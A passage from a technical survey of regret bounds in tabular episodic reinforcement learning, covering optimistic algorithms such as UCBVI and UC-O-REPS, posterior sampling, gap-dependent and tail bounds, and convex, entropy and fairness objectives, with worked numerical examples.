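The bound must account for the agent planning with counts from the start of the episode, since it may visit a state-action pair up to H times before updating them. Once a count has reached H, it can at most double within an episode, which changes the width by a factor of at most √2. Visits before that point add at most about H²SA to the regret. The bound must also account for the difference between the lemma's expected sum along the path and the actual visits recorded in the counts. This difference has mean zero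 and adds only about H√T over all episodes.

Multiplying H by the √S in the width and by √(SAT) gives a regret bound of HS√(AT), or S√(H³AK), up to logarithmic factors. If the transitions vary with the step, the agent must keep HSA counts instead of SA, and the bound grows by a factor of √H.

### Any bounded score of the trajectory

The Bellman equation made the lemma easy to prove, but the lemma doesn't depend on it. Suppose that a known function f gives each complete trajectory a score between 0 and G, and that the policy may use the whole history. Then for any two models P̃ and P,

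|expected f under P̃ − expected f under P| ≤ (G/2)·E[ Σₕ ‖P̃(·|sₕ,aₕ) − P(·|sₕ,aₕ)‖₁ ],

where the bars with subscript 1 denote the L1 distance and the expectation is again over episodes in the true environment.

To prove this, we change the model one transition at a time. Let mixture h use the true transitions for the first h steps and P̃ afterwards. Mixture 0 is P̃ throughout and mixture H is P throughout, so the difference between the two expected scores is the sum of the H differences between neighbouring mixtures. Mixtures h − 1 and h have the same distribution of histories up to the state and action at step h, and differ only in the next transition. Let W(s′) be the expected score given that history and next state s′, with P̃ used for all later transitions. The expected scores of the two mixtures then differ by the average of Σ (P̃ − P)(s′|sₕ,aₕ)·W(s′). W lies between 0 and G, so subtracting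 G/2 from it, as before, bounds this sum by G/2 times the L1 distance.

W may depend on the whole history, and the proof uses only the range of W. The Markov property matters only because it makes the distribution of the next state depend on just the current state and action, so the counts N(s,a) are enough to estimate it. The optimistic model doesn't have to be Markov. It may use a different distribution after every history, provided each lies within the width for the current state-action pair.

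The other steps carry over without change. The confidence set concerns only transitions, the planned score is at least the best true score if the planner really finds the maximum, and the widths add up as before. With step-independent transitions, regret is therefore of order

G·S·√(AHK),

up to logarithms, and setting G = H recovers the bound for expected reward. Consider a score of 1 for covering every room of a building and 0 otherwise, with 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps. There are about 10²⁶ possible trajectories, but the bound is only about 63√K, apart from constants and logarithms. An agent that treated every history as a new state and learned about each separately would never finish.

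So learning with a bounded score is no harder than learning with expected reward. The difficulty is in planning, because the algorithm must find the history-dependent policy and the plausible model that together maximise the expected score. That problem is NP-hard for some scores even when the model is known. Extended value iteration avoids this difficulty for expected reward only because a single number per state summarises the future.

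### Removing the extra factors of S and H

For expected reward with fixed transitions, the bound S√(H³AK) is √(HS) times the lowest possible. The extra √S arises because the L1 width covers errors in every direction, although the agent uses its estimates only to average one function, the value of the next state. The extra √H arises because the proof allows that value to vary over its full range at every step.

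Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, removed both factors from the leading term. Their algorithm, UCBVI ("upper confidence bound value iteration"), runs backward induction with the observed frequencies and adds an exploration bonus b to every action:

Qₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + Σ P̂(s′|s,a)·Vₕ₊₁(s′) + b(s,a),

capped at H and at the estimate from the previous episode. The simpler of their two bonuses is 7HL/√N(s,a), where L is a logarithm. It has no factor of S. The optimal value function V⋆ₕ₊₁ is unknown but fixed, so its average over N observed next states obeys Hoeffding's inequality, like the average of any other bounded quantity. The bonus exceeds the likely error of that one average. If the computed values at step h + 1 are at least V⋆, the bonus then makes those at step h at least V⋆ too. Optimism follows by induction, without a set of plausible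 models.

The regret proof also has to deal with the computed values Vₕ₊₁, which depend on the same data as P̂. Azar and colleagues split the error (P̂ − P)V into (P̂ − P)V⋆, where Hoeffding's inequality applies, and (P̂ − P)(V − V⋆), a product of two errors that both shrink. For next states that are likely enough given the number of visits, the product is at most 1/H of the gap between planned and true value one step later. Over H steps, this multiplies the regret by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than e. The remaining next states add a term of order H²S²A. The regret is at most

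20·H^1.5·L·√(SAK) + 250·H²S²A·L².

The second term hardly grows with K, but it is large. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a failure probability of 0.05, the bound drops below HK, the largest possible regret, only after about 800 million episodes.

To remove the remaining √H, Azar and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which uses the variance of the next value instead of its range. The error of an average over N samples is then about √(variance/N), plus a term of order H/N. The standard deviation can be much smaller than the range. For example, if an action leads to a state worth H with probability 1/100 and otherwise to a state worth nothing, the standard deviation is about H/10, compared with H/2 if the two states were equally likely.

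Large variances also cannot occur at every step of an episode. For a fixed deterministic policy, the return minus its mean is a sum of surprises, one per step, each equal to the value of the state reached minus the average value of the states the agent could have reached. Each surprise has mean zero given the past, so they are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the return (the law of total variance). The return lies between 0 and H, so the variances sum to at most H²/4, whereas bounding each step separately would allow H times as much. For example, if one coin toss at the start decides whether the agent receives H or nothing, later steps add no variance.

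The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a regret bound. The sum of √(variance/N) over all steps is at most the square root of the summed variances times the square root of the summed 1/N. The variances sum to at most about H²K and the 1/N terms to about SA·log T, so the leading term is H√(SAK), which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. Because V⋆ is unknown, the algorithm has to use the observed variance of its own values, which may be too small. Azar and colleagues add another bonus to compensate.

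Variance can also tighten a confidence set. A per-entry set limits the error of each next-state probability separately, to about √(P̂(s′|s,a)/N) plus a term of order 1/N. The main terms sum to at most √(Γ/N) over all next states, where Γ is the largest number of next states any action can lead to. In an environment with 1,000 states where every action has only two possible outcomes, the set is about 22 times narrower than an L1 set. The limit for a transition the agent has never seen also shrinks like 1/N instead of 1/√N, so these transitions lose their influence sooner.

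UCBVI achieves lower regret for expected reward, but its bonus requires a single fixed function of the next state at each step. Under a general trajectory score, this function changes with the history. A per-entry set does not depend on values, so an agent can use it with any bounded score.

### The best bounds so far

UCBVI's regret bound has a burn-in, the number of episodes that must pass before its leading term dominates. When the transitions vary with the step, the burn-in is about S³AH³, or two million episodes with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps. It again comes from the dependence between estimated transitions and estimated values. Zhang and colleagues separated the two without discarding data, and achieved a regret bound of √(H³SAK) for every K above SAH, or 200 episodes in this example. With fewer episodes, no algorithm can guarantee regret much less than HK.

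Their bound still contains log⁵ under the square root. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, removed the logarithm from the leading term and proved expected regret of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A·log²K.

They did so by giving up strict optimism. To keep the planned values above the optimum for every pair in every episode, each bonus normally needs a factor of about √log K, which carries over to the regret. Their bonuses instead contain a logarithm that shrinks as visits accumulate, an idea from the bandit algorithm MOSS. The planned value may then fall below V⋆, so the proof must bound the shortfall. The shortfall at each step is at most the amount that arises there plus (1 + 1/(4H)) times the average shortfall at the next step. Over H steps, these factors multiply to less than 2, so the shortfalls do not grow much as they accumulate.

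This improves on Zhang and colleagues' 2023 result only for large K, because the bound again includes a burn-in term. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and all constants equal to 1, the leading term exceeds the burn-in term only after about 10¹² episodes.

The table lists these bounds for a total reward of at most H, omitting constants and logarithms. The full bound in the last row has no logarithm in its leading term.

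| Method | Transitions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| L1 confidence set | same at every step | S√(H³AK) + H²SA |
| UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus | same at every step | √(H³SAK) + H²S²A |
| UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | same at every step | √(H²SAK) + √(H³K) + H²S²A |
| Zhang and colleagues | vary with the step | √(H³SAK), or HK if smaller |
| Zamir and colleagues | vary with the step | √(H³SAK) + H³S²A |

When the transitions are the same at every step and the total reward is at most 1, it remained unclear whether regret has to grow with H at all. The optimal value function is different at each step, so one estimated distribution must give accurate averages for H functions, and a union bound over them introduces a factor of log H. Zhou and colleagues avoid this factor by noting that, with nonnegative rewards, the optimal values can only fall as fewer steps remain. After rounding to multiples of ε, at most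 1 + S/ε different functions are left, however long the episode is. The proof uses a more careful rounding, because simple rounding can create variance that wasn't there. An earlier bound of √(SAK·log H) + S²A·log H is still smaller in most realistic cases. With 10 states, 2 actions and a million steps per episode, its second term is about 2,800, while the S⁸A³ term in the newer bound is 800 million.

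### A confidence set is an exploration bonus

UCRL2 searches over models and UCBVI adds bonuses. In *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Pike-Burke (2020) proved that, for a broad class of confidence sets, every method that searches over models is also a method that adds bonuses. The two families had seemed separate until then.

They start from the linear program for a known model. It maximises the sum of qₕ(s,a)·rₕ(s,a) over occupancy measures, subject to flow constraints: the probability of being in a state at step h + 1 must equal the probability of arriving there from step h. An optimist also chooses the model, so the flow constraints contain products of two unknowns, q and P̃, and the problem is no longer convex. Neu and Pike-Burke replace the products with a new variable,

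Jₕ(s,a,s′) = qₕ(s,a)·P̃ₕ(s′|s,a),

the probability of being in s, taking a and moving to s′. The flow constraints are linear in J. If the distance that defines the set is convex and scales in proportion to its arguments, as the L1 distance does, the confidence constraints are convex in q and J as well.

A convex problem of this kind has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual variables are state values, and the dual problem is to make the starting value as small as possible while satisfying, for every state, action and step,

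Vₕ(s) ≥ rₕ(s,a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′|s,a)·Vₕ₊₁(s′) + bₕ(s,a).

Backward induction solves it. The bonus bₕ(s,a) is the largest amount by which a plausible distribution can raise the average next value above its estimate:

bₕ(s,a) = max over plausible P̃ of Σ (P̃ − P̂)(s′|s,a)·Vₕ₊₁(s′).

For an L1 set, the bonus is at most half the width times the range of the next values. In the earlier example, with outcomes worth 1, 0.5 and 0 and a width of 0.5, this bound is 0.25. The exact bonus was 0.225 because the worst outcome had less than 0.25 probability to remove. If the set instead limits the chi-squared distance, which divides each squared error by the observed frequency, the bonus is at most the standard deviation of the next value times the square root of the limit. A set of models can therefore also produce a Bernstein-style bonus.

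The agent may also replace the exact bonus with an upper bound that is easier to compute, as long as the agent caps the values at the number of steps remaining. Regret is then at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path, plus a term of order H√T. The probabilistic part of the proof therefore reduces to showing that the true model is in the set.

The equivalence doesn't make the two approaches equally good. For transitions that vary by step, Neu and Pike-Burke derive regret bounds that exceed the lowest possible by a factor of √Γ with per-entry sets and √S with chi-squared sets. In principle, a set could reproduce UCBVI's smaller bonus by limiting only the error in the average next value. But this set would depend on values the agent computes from the same data, and showing that it contains the true model would be as hard as the original analysis.

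### Where optimism explores too much

A worst-case bound covers the hardest problem of a given size, and most problems are easier. The gap of an action is V⋆ₕ(s) − Q⋆ₕ(s,a), the value lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. An agent needs about log K/gap² trials to recognise an inferior action and loses the gap each time, so one might hope for regret of about log K times the sum of 1/gap over inferior actions. Simchowitz and Jamieson proved a bound of this form for an optimistic algorithm, but with extra powers of H and an additional term that counts the reciprocal of the smallest gap about S times, even if only one action has that gap.

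They also showed that the optimistic algorithms of the time could not avoid this. Xu, Ma and Du (2021) give a simplified version of the example in *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap*. The agent starts with two actions. One leads to a state where the best action's reward averages 0.5 + Δ, and the other leads at random to one of about S states where the best action's reward averages 0.5. The agent has to learn these rewards from noisy samples. In each of the later states, the wrong action gives 0, so the agent soon knows what to do there. It only has to find out which starting action is better.

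An optimistic agent adds a bonus in each of the S states, and the planned value of the random route includes the average of these bonuses. The agent keeps taking that route until the average falls below Δ, which requires about 1/Δ² visits to each state. Each visit adds Δ to the regret, which totals about S/Δ. Once it had learned the right actions, an agent that averaged its rewards from the random route would need only about 1/Δ² visits in total, for a regret of about 1/Δ. With S = 50 and Δ = 0.001, the two regrets are 50,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

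The extra factor comes from treating the states separately. The estimates in the S states have independent errors, which largely cancel in the average, but the bonuses don't cancel. An optimistic algorithm therefore plans as if the agent had been unlucky in all S states at once, which is extremely unlikely. Treating the states separately also makes extended value iteration fast. A set that limited the combined error would be smaller but harder to search.

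The example is consistent with the minimax results. If Δ is about √(S/K), a regret of S/Δ is √(SK), which is the lowest possible worst-case regret for two actions. An algorithm can be optimal in the worst case and still have S times more regret than necessary on an easier problem.

Xu and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids the waste. It keeps both a lower and an upper bound on each action's value and discards any action whose upper bound is below another's lower bound. In states with only one action left, it estimates the future from average observed rewards instead of adding a bonus state by state. Among the remaining actions, it tries the one with the widest interval, not the one with the highest upper bound. Their regret bound has no S/Δ term if every state has a unique best action, though it depends on higher powers of H. They also prove that when many state-action pairs tie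 for best, every algorithm with consistently low regret has a similar extra term in some problems, so optimism is not the cause in those cases.

Older proofs overstated the regret of optimistic algorithms. In *Beyond Value-Function Gaps*, Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021) observe that an agent doesn't need to learn the best action in a state it reaches only through a serious mistake, such as a driver running a red light at a busy crossing. The older bounds still include the small gaps between actions in such states. Dann and colleagues account for how much the agent has already lost on the way to a state, and they prove a better bound for the same optimistic algorithm. In their example, a first mistake loses 0.5 in reward and a later choice matters by only 1/√K, so the older bound grows like √K while the new one grows like log K. But they also prove that optimistic algorithms miss the best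 achievable regret even in some deterministic environments with more than one optimal policy.

### Rare episodes of very large regret

A regret bound that holds with probability 1 − δ does not rule out regret as large as HK when the bound fails. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, report a result of Fan and Glynn on bandit algorithms tuned to reach Lai and Robbins's minimum expected regret. For these algorithms, the probability that regret exceeds x falls roughly like 1/x, so doubling x only halves the probability. This happens because the tuning makes the algorithm explore as little as possible. If the best arm does badly in its first few trials, the algorithm may return to it too rarely to correct the mistake.

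This worry is reasonable for decision processes too, since they include bandits as a special case, though nobody has shown that UCBVI has such a heavy tail, and its bonuses are much larger than the minimal ones in the bandit result. Khodadadian and Moharrami prove upper bounds on the tail for a version with still larger bonuses, in which K^α replaces the usual logarithm. With α = 1/2, their bound on the probability of large regret falls as fast as the tail of a normal distribution until the regret is of order K^0.75, and more slowly after that. The larger bonuses also raise the bound on expected regret, which grows like K^α divided by the smallest gap. For a million episodes, K^0.5 is 1,000, while log K is about 14.

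### Posterior sampling

The main alternative to optimism is posterior sampling. The agent starts with a prior over models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before each episode, it draws one model at random from the posterior, instead of searching for the best plausible model, and follows the best policy for the model it drew. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for choosing between two treatments, and Strens applied it to Markov decision processes in 2000.

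In the two-route example, suppose the agent knows the value of the sure route and starts with a uniform prior on the gamble's success probability. If the first gamble fails, the agent still has a 25% chance of drawing a probability above 0.5 and gambling again in the next episode. After 60 successes in 100 gambles, it gambles about 98% of the time.

Random draws should also help in the example with S uncertain states, because the agent doesn't have to act as though every state were better than it looks. Some sampled values are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel in the average, as the true estimation errors do.

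Azar and colleagues noted in 2017 that the existing guarantees for plain posterior sampling covered only Bayesian regret, which averages over environments drawn from the prior. The proof changes only the second step of the standard argument. Given the data, the sampled model and the true model have the same distribution, so the planned value equals V⋆ on average instead of exceeding it. In one fixed environment, however, the sampled value may repeatedly be too low, and the step fails. One remedy is to draw several models and use the most favourable, which restores optimism. Zamir and colleagues list one method based on posterior sampling, OPSRL, among those that match √(H³SAK) up to logarithmic factors, and it is an optimistic variant.

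For objectives other than expected reward, posterior sampling has a practical advantage over optimism because the agent plans in a single sampled model instead of optimizing jointly over policies and models. Planning in the sampled model is still NP-hard if it is NP-hard in a known model. The Bayesian regret argument doesn't depend on the objective, so for a trajectory score between 0 and G it gives Bayesian regret of order G·S·√(AHK), up to logarithms.

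## Convex objectives on visit frequencies: planning over the whole confidence set (2019)

An optimistic agent must search over policies and plausible models together. For expected reward, extended value iteration does this efficiently because one number per state summarises the future. Entropy and other concave functions of the occupancy measure cannot be summarised this way. Rosenberg and Mansour (2019), in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the joint search is still a convex problem if one list of probabilities describes both the model and the policy.

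### One list for the model and the policy

The list is the one that Neu and Pike-Burke used a year later under the name J. Its entry qₕ(s,a,s′) is the probability of being in s at step h, taking action a and moving to s′. At each step the entries sum to 1, at step 1 they are all on the start state, and the flow constraints link each step to the next:

Σ qₕ(s,a,s′) over s and a = Σ qₕ₊₁(s′,a,s″) over a and s″.

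Any nonnegative list that meets these conditions comes from some policy in some model. Summing qₕ(s,a,s′) over next states gives the ordinary occupancy measure qₕ(s,a), which determines the policy as before. The list also determines the model:

P̃ₕ(s′|s,a) = qₕ(s,a,s′) / qₕ(s,a),

So far the model could be anything, and the agent still has to restrict it to the confidence set. The L1 limit applies to P̃, which is a ratio of two unknowns, and limits on ratios are often not convex. But multiplying the limit by qₕ(s,a) gives

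Σ |qₕ(s,a,s′) − P̂ₕ(s′|s,a)·qₕ(s,a)| ≤ wₕ(s,a)·qₕ(s,a), with the sum over s′.

The observed frequencies P̂ and the widths w are known numbers, so adding one variable for each absolute value turns this constraint into linear inequalities. The lists that satisfy all the conditions form a polytope, and maximising a concave function over a polytope is a standard convex problem.

The set is convex because the average of two valid lists is also valid. At each state-action pair, the averaged list's model is a weighted average of the two original models, with more weight on the one whose policy visits the pair more often. Both models are within the width of the observed frequencies, so their average is too. This works because the confidence set limits each pair separately.

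Even if the true transitions are the same at every step, the agent can choose a model whose transitions differ between steps. Requiring them to be the same would destroy convexity, because it would force ratios of different variables to be equal. Without this requirement, the set contains more models, but it still contains the true one, and the regret argument does not require the chosen model to be the same at every step.

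The drawback is the size of the problem. With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, the list has HS²A = 4,000 entries and needs as many extra variables. A modern solver can handle this easily, but the number of entries grows with the square of the number of states. This is one reason Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues (2025) use exploration bonuses instead in *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning*.

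### The most favourable model for entropy

In the two-route example, after 60 successes in 100 gambles, the plausible success probabilities ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. For expected reward, the most favourable value is 0.74. Suppose the agent instead wants to maximise the entropy of the final state.

Let m, g and b be the probabilities of ending in M, G and B. They sum to 1, and the agent gambles with probability g + b. The confidence set requires

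0.46·(g + b) ≤ g ≤ 0.74·(g + b),

which is linear in g and b. The entropy of three outcomes is largest when each has probability 1/3, and this point satisfies the constraint. The optimistic plan is therefore to gamble with probability 2/3, in a model where half of all gambles succeed. The planned entropy is log 3, about 1.099 nats. If the agent had assumed the success probability of 0.74 that suits expected reward, the best it could have planned for is 1.020.

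So the most favourable model depends on the objective, and it need not lie on the edge of the confidence set. Extended value iteration could not have found this model, because the method always shifts as much probability towards the better states as the confidence set allows. Under the entropy objective, a state is worth more when the agent would otherwise visit it rarely, so there is no fixed ranking of states.

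After 1,000 gambles with the same success rate, the plausible range narrows to about 0.557 to 0.643. An agent that maximises expected reward then plans with the highest value, 0.643, and one that maximises entropy plans with the lowest, 0.557.

The entropy plan's actual loss is also much smaller than its overestimate. If the true success probability is 0.6, the planned entropy is too high by about 0.013. But gambling with probability 2/3 instead of the ideal 0.66 loses only about 0.00005, roughly 300 times less, because entropy is nearly flat around its maximum. The regret proof bounds the regret by the whole overestimate, so the bound can be very loose for such objectives.

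### UC-O-REPS

Rosenberg and Mansour developed the joint list for a harder problem, in which the losses may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Each transition has a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent sees the episode's loss function only after the episode ends. The agent aims to minimise the sum over episodes k of a convex function fₖ of its occupancy measure. Regret is the difference between this sum and that of the best single policy in hindsight.

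Planning for the most recent loss function would work poorly here. If the better route alternated between episodes, the agent would take the previous episode's better route and be wrong every time, while a fixed route would be wrong only half the time.

The agent therefore moves its plan only a little after each episode. The method is UC-O-REPS, for "upper confidence online relative entropy policy search":

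1. Play the current policy for one episode, observe the loss function and update the visit counts.
2. If some pair's count has doubled since the current epoch began, start a new epoch with new frequencies, new widths and a new polytope.
3. Compute a subgradient of fₖ at the current list. This is the slope of the objective in each entry (or, at a kink, any slope that keeps the tangent below the function).
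4. Multiply each entry of the list by exp(−η × its slope), where the step size η is of order 1/√K.
5. Find the list in the polytope with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the result, and read off the next policy.

Steps 3 to 5 are an instance of mirror descent, a version of gradient descent that suits probabilities because it multiplies them by positive factors, which keeps them positive. With η = 0.1, an entry with slope 1 shrinks by about 10%, and an entry with slope 0 stays the same. The updated list usually violates the flow conditions, and the projection in step 5 restores them. Rosenberg and Mansour reduce the projection to a convex problem whose only constraints are that some variables be nonnegative.

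The optimism comes from the projection, which can use any model in the confidence set to bring the plan closer to the low-loss list from step 4, so the agent does not search for the best model explicitly. With high probability, the polytope also contains the visit frequencies of the best fixed policy under the true model. Mirror descent guarantees that the total planned loss is not much higher than that of any point in the polytope. This guarantee replaces the step of the standard argument in which the planned value is at least the optimum, which holds here only approximately and on average over the episodes.

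Rosenberg and Mansour assume a layered environment, where each state belongs to one step only. Let X be the number of states in all layers together, and suppose that no slope exceeds G. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret is at most

15·G·H·X·√(AK·log(KXA/δ)).

This bound often appears as HS√(AK), where S is the total number of states. Here S is the number of states at each of the H steps, so the total is X = HS and the bound is of order G·H²·S·√(AK). For ordinary expected loss, G = 1 and the total loss per episode is at most H. The bound then matches the one from an L1 confidence set for expected reward when transitions vary with the step.

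Nearly all of the regret bound comes from learning the transitions. With 100 states in total, 2 actions, 10 steps, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the part due to changing losses is about 1,500 times smaller than the part due to errors in the estimated transitions. The constants are again large, so for expected loss in this environment, the bound drops below the trivial value HK only after about 120 million episodes.

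In *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2020), Jin, Jin and colleagues later achieved regret of the same order when the agent sees only the losses on its own path. They replaced the L1 confidence set with separate limits on the probability of each next state, and estimated the unseen losses optimistically. Their result covers expected loss but not general convex objectives.

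### Regret for a fixed objective

When the objective F is the same in every episode, the agent can maximise it over the polytope at the start of each episode or epoch, without mirror descent. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Markov Decision Process Using Linear Programming* (Leon and Etesami, 2023) does this for expected reward, where the agent finds each plan by solving a linear program. The paper's proof extends to other objectives with one change.

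Suppose that F is G-Lipschitz, meaning that for any two occupancy measures

|F(q) − F(q′)| ≤ G·Σ |qₕ(s,a) − q′ₕ(s,a)|, with the sum over steps, states and actions.

For expected reward with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, G = 1. Let q̃ be the planned occupancy measure for an episode, and q the one the same policy produces in the true environment. If the true model is in the confidence set, the optimal occupancy measure q⋆ is in the polytope, so F(q̃) ≥ F(q⋆). The regret of the episode is then at most F(q̃) − F(q), which is at most G times the L1 distance between q̃ and q.

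To bound that distance, follow the two measures through the episode. They agree at step 1, because the start state and the policy are the same. Between steps h and h + 1, they can move apart only because the transitions differ:

distance at h + 1 ≤ distance at h + E[ ‖P̃ₕ(·|sₕ,aₕ) − Pₕ(·|sₕ,aₕ)‖₁ ],

with the expectation over the true environment. The first term is there because sending two distributions through the same transitions cannot increase their distance. Choosing actions adds nothing, since both measures use the same policy. In the entropy example, the planned transitions (0.5, 0.5) and the true ones (0.6, 0.4) are 0.2 apart, and the agent gambles with probability 2/3. The final distributions are therefore 0.133 apart.

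An error at one step can persist for the rest of the episode, so it counts at most H times in the total distance. As before, the two models are at most 2w apart. (Rosenberg and Mansour's proof has w here, and Leon and Etesami use the correct 2w, which affects only the constant.) The regret of one episode is therefore at most

2·G·H·E[ Σₕ wₕ(sₕ,aₕ) ].

The widths add up exactly as they do for expected reward. Apart from logarithms and lower-order terms, the total regret is of order

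- G·S·√(H³AK) if the transitions are the same at every step,
- G·H²·S·√(AK) if they vary with the step.

The proof differs from the standard four-step argument only in how it compares planned and true value, using the Lipschitz condition instead of the value-difference lemma.

The proof never uses the concavity of F, so the same regret bound would hold for any Lipschitz function that the agent could maximise over the polytope. Concavity makes this maximisation tractable because a concave function has no local maxima that are worse than the global one, whereas maximising even a convex quadratic over a polytope is NP-hard in general. If the solver's answer is always within ε of the maximum, the regret grows by at most εK, so an accuracy of 1/√K is enough.

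The regret proof for UC-O-REPS, by contrast, needs convexity. It replaces each changing objective with its tangent, which bounds the regret only if the objective is convex. Lin and colleagues also use concavity after learning ends. Consider a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random before each episode. If F is concave, the objective value of the mixture's combined visit frequencies is at least the average of the policies' individual values, so low regret yields a good mixture.

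### What the Lipschitz condition rules out

Entropy fails the condition because the slope of −q·log q grows without limit as q approaches zero, so a tiny error in the frequency of a very rare state can change the entropy by many times the size of the error. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) uses a smoothed version from earlier work by Hazan and colleagues, which replaces each term with q·log(1/(q + μ)) for a small μ. The slope is then at most about log(1/μ), and smoothing lowers the entropy by at most μ per term.

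Smoothing only slightly weakens the bound in the fixed-objective proof. With μ = 1/K, it adds at most HSA to the regret over all K episodes, and G is about log K, or 14 for a million episodes. The regret bound for entropy therefore still grows as √K, with an extra factor of log K. Smoothing weakens the bounds much more for algorithms whose analysis depends on how fast the slope changes, because that rate is about 1/μ.

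Rosenberg and Mansour's "risk" criterion satisfies the condition, but the name is misleading. It combines a power of the total loss with powers of the losses at single steps:

α·(Σ vₕ)^c + (1 − α)·Σ vₕ^c, with c > 1.

However, vₕ is by definition the expected loss at step h, so variation between episodes does not affect the criterion. In the two-route example, let the loss be 1 minus the reward. The expected loss is 0.5 for "sure" and 0.4 for "gamble". With c = 2, the criterion gives 0.25 and 0.16, so the gamble scores better. The same is true for every α and c, because with only one loss per episode the criterion is an increasing function of the expected loss.

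In their proof that the criterion is convex, the power instead applies to each loss before averaging, so the second term becomes the expected value of the loss to the power c. With α = 0 and c = 2, the gamble now scores 0.4 and the sure route still scores 0.25, which reverses the ranking. The two versions are different objectives, but both are convex and the regret theorem covers both. Even the version in the proof does not depend on whether large losses at different steps tend to occur in the same episode, which a measure of the risk of the total return has to take into account.

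### One long run instead of many episodes

Cheung studies convex objectives without restarts. The agent acts for T steps in an environment with the same transitions at every step, and each action produces a vector of d outcomes between 0 and 1. The goal is to maximise a concave function g of the average outcome vector over the whole run. For exploration, each state has an outcome that equals 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise, and g is the entropy. The objective is applied to the visits pooled over the whole run, whereas episodic regret evaluates each policy separately.

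In a long run, it may be impossible to achieve the best balance with any fixed policy. Cheung's example has a central hub and d remote states. The agent gets one unit of outcome j for each step it stays in the jth remote state, and nothing while travelling. The objective is highest when every outcome averages 1/d per step, so the ideal agent divides its time equally between the remote states and spends almost none of it travelling.

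A stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, cannot do this. If the agent never leaves a remote state, it gets only one outcome. If it leaves with some fixed probability, it spends a constant share of its time travelling. With two remote states next to the hub and a 1% chance of leaving at each step, travel takes up about 2% of all steps. Lowering the chance of leaving reduces this loss but never removes it. The agent needs to make its stays longer and longer, which requires keeping track of time or its past outcomes.

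Cheung proves that an agent that moves T^α times or more loses order T^(α−1) per step to travel. If the agent moves less often, it either wastes as much time in other ways or, at some point in the second half of the run, is out of balance by order D/T^α, where D is the diameter. The two losses shrink at the same rate when α = 1/2, so the agent should move about √T times. This problem doesn't arise in episodes, where the agent can choose a destination at random after each restart.

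Cheung's algorithm, Toc-UCRL2, turns the concave objective g into a sequence of ordinary rewards. For each outcome, the slope of g at the current average measures how much a little more of that outcome would increase g. The agent uses these slopes as rewards and plans with extended value iteration, as in UCRL2. Outcomes that the agent has neglected have high slopes, so it seeks them.

If the agent updated the slopes at every step, it would move between states far too often, because another state would look better as soon as it had collected one unit in a remote state. Cheung shows that this can cause a constant loss per step. UCRL2's doubling rule changes policy too rarely, only about SA·log T times. The gradient threshold makes the agent replan at a rate between these two. During an epoch, the agent keeps its policy and, at each step, adds the distance between the current slopes and those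 at the start of the epoch to a running sum. It plans again when this sum exceeds a threshold Q, or when a count doubles.

This produces about the right number of moves when the slopes of g change smoothly. After τ steps, another n steps change the average, and hence the slopes, by about n/τ. The sum of these changes over those n steps is about n²/τ, which reaches Q when n is about √(Qτ). Epoch length therefore grows like √τ, so a run of T steps has about √T epochs.

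For smooth objectives, the loss per step falls like 1/√T, the same rate UCRL2 achieves for a single reward. If g is Lipschitz but not smooth, Cheung proves only a T^(−1/3) rate. The bound for entropy is also T^(−1/3), because the smoothed entropy's slope changes so quickly near zero. Cheung left open whether the slower rate is unavoidable. In the episodic setting, the Lipschitz proof gives the 1/√T rate for all of these objectives, so smoothness matters only for the planning method.

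### Fairness between several reward functions

Suppose that a policy affects n people, each with their own reward function. Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, apply optimistic planning to three ways of combining their expected returns V₁, …, Vₙ:

- Minimum welfare is the smallest of the returns.
- Generalised Gini welfare is a weighted average of them, with larger weights for people who are worse off.
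- Nash welfare is their product.

Each person's return is linear in the occupancy measure, but combinations such as minimum welfare and Nash welfare are not. In the two-route example, suppose one person receives 1 if the agent ends in G and another receives 1 if it ends in M. If the agent gambles with probability p, their returns are 0.6p and 1 − p. Minimum welfare is highest at p = 0.625, where both get 0.375. Nash welfare is highest at p = 0.5, where they get 0.3 and 0.5.

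Suppose the success probability is again uncertain, between 0.46 and 0.74. Both objectives are highest at 0.74, so the agent plans with that value. Under minimum welfare, it gambles with probability 0.575, and the first person actually gets 0.345 instead of 0.375. Under Nash welfare, it still chooses p = 0.5 and loses nothing, because the success probability only scales the product and does not affect the best p. This result is special to the example, but it follows from a general property of Nash welfare, which ranks policies the same way if one person's rewards are all multiplied by the same number. Mandal and Gan prove that, when every state has at least four actions, Nash welfare is the only measure, apart from others that give the same ranking, that satisfies this kind of independence along with three other axioms.

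The regret bounds follow from the Lipschitz argument. If each person's return changes by at most ε, then the minimum return and a weighted average of the sorted returns also change by at most ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Mandal and Gan obtain a regret bound of H²S√(AK) for both objectives, regardless of the number of people. Their model has the same transitions at every step, and for this case the general argument above gives a bound smaller by a factor of √H.

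For Nash welfare, their upper bound is n·H^(n+1)·S·√(AK), and they prove that exponential growth in n is unavoidable, with a lower bound of order n·(H/2)ⁿ·√(SAK). This growth mostly reflects the units, since a product of n returns, each up to H, can be as large as Hⁿ. If the rewards are rescaled so that each person's return is at most 1, the upper bound becomes n·H·S·√(AK), which is linear in n.

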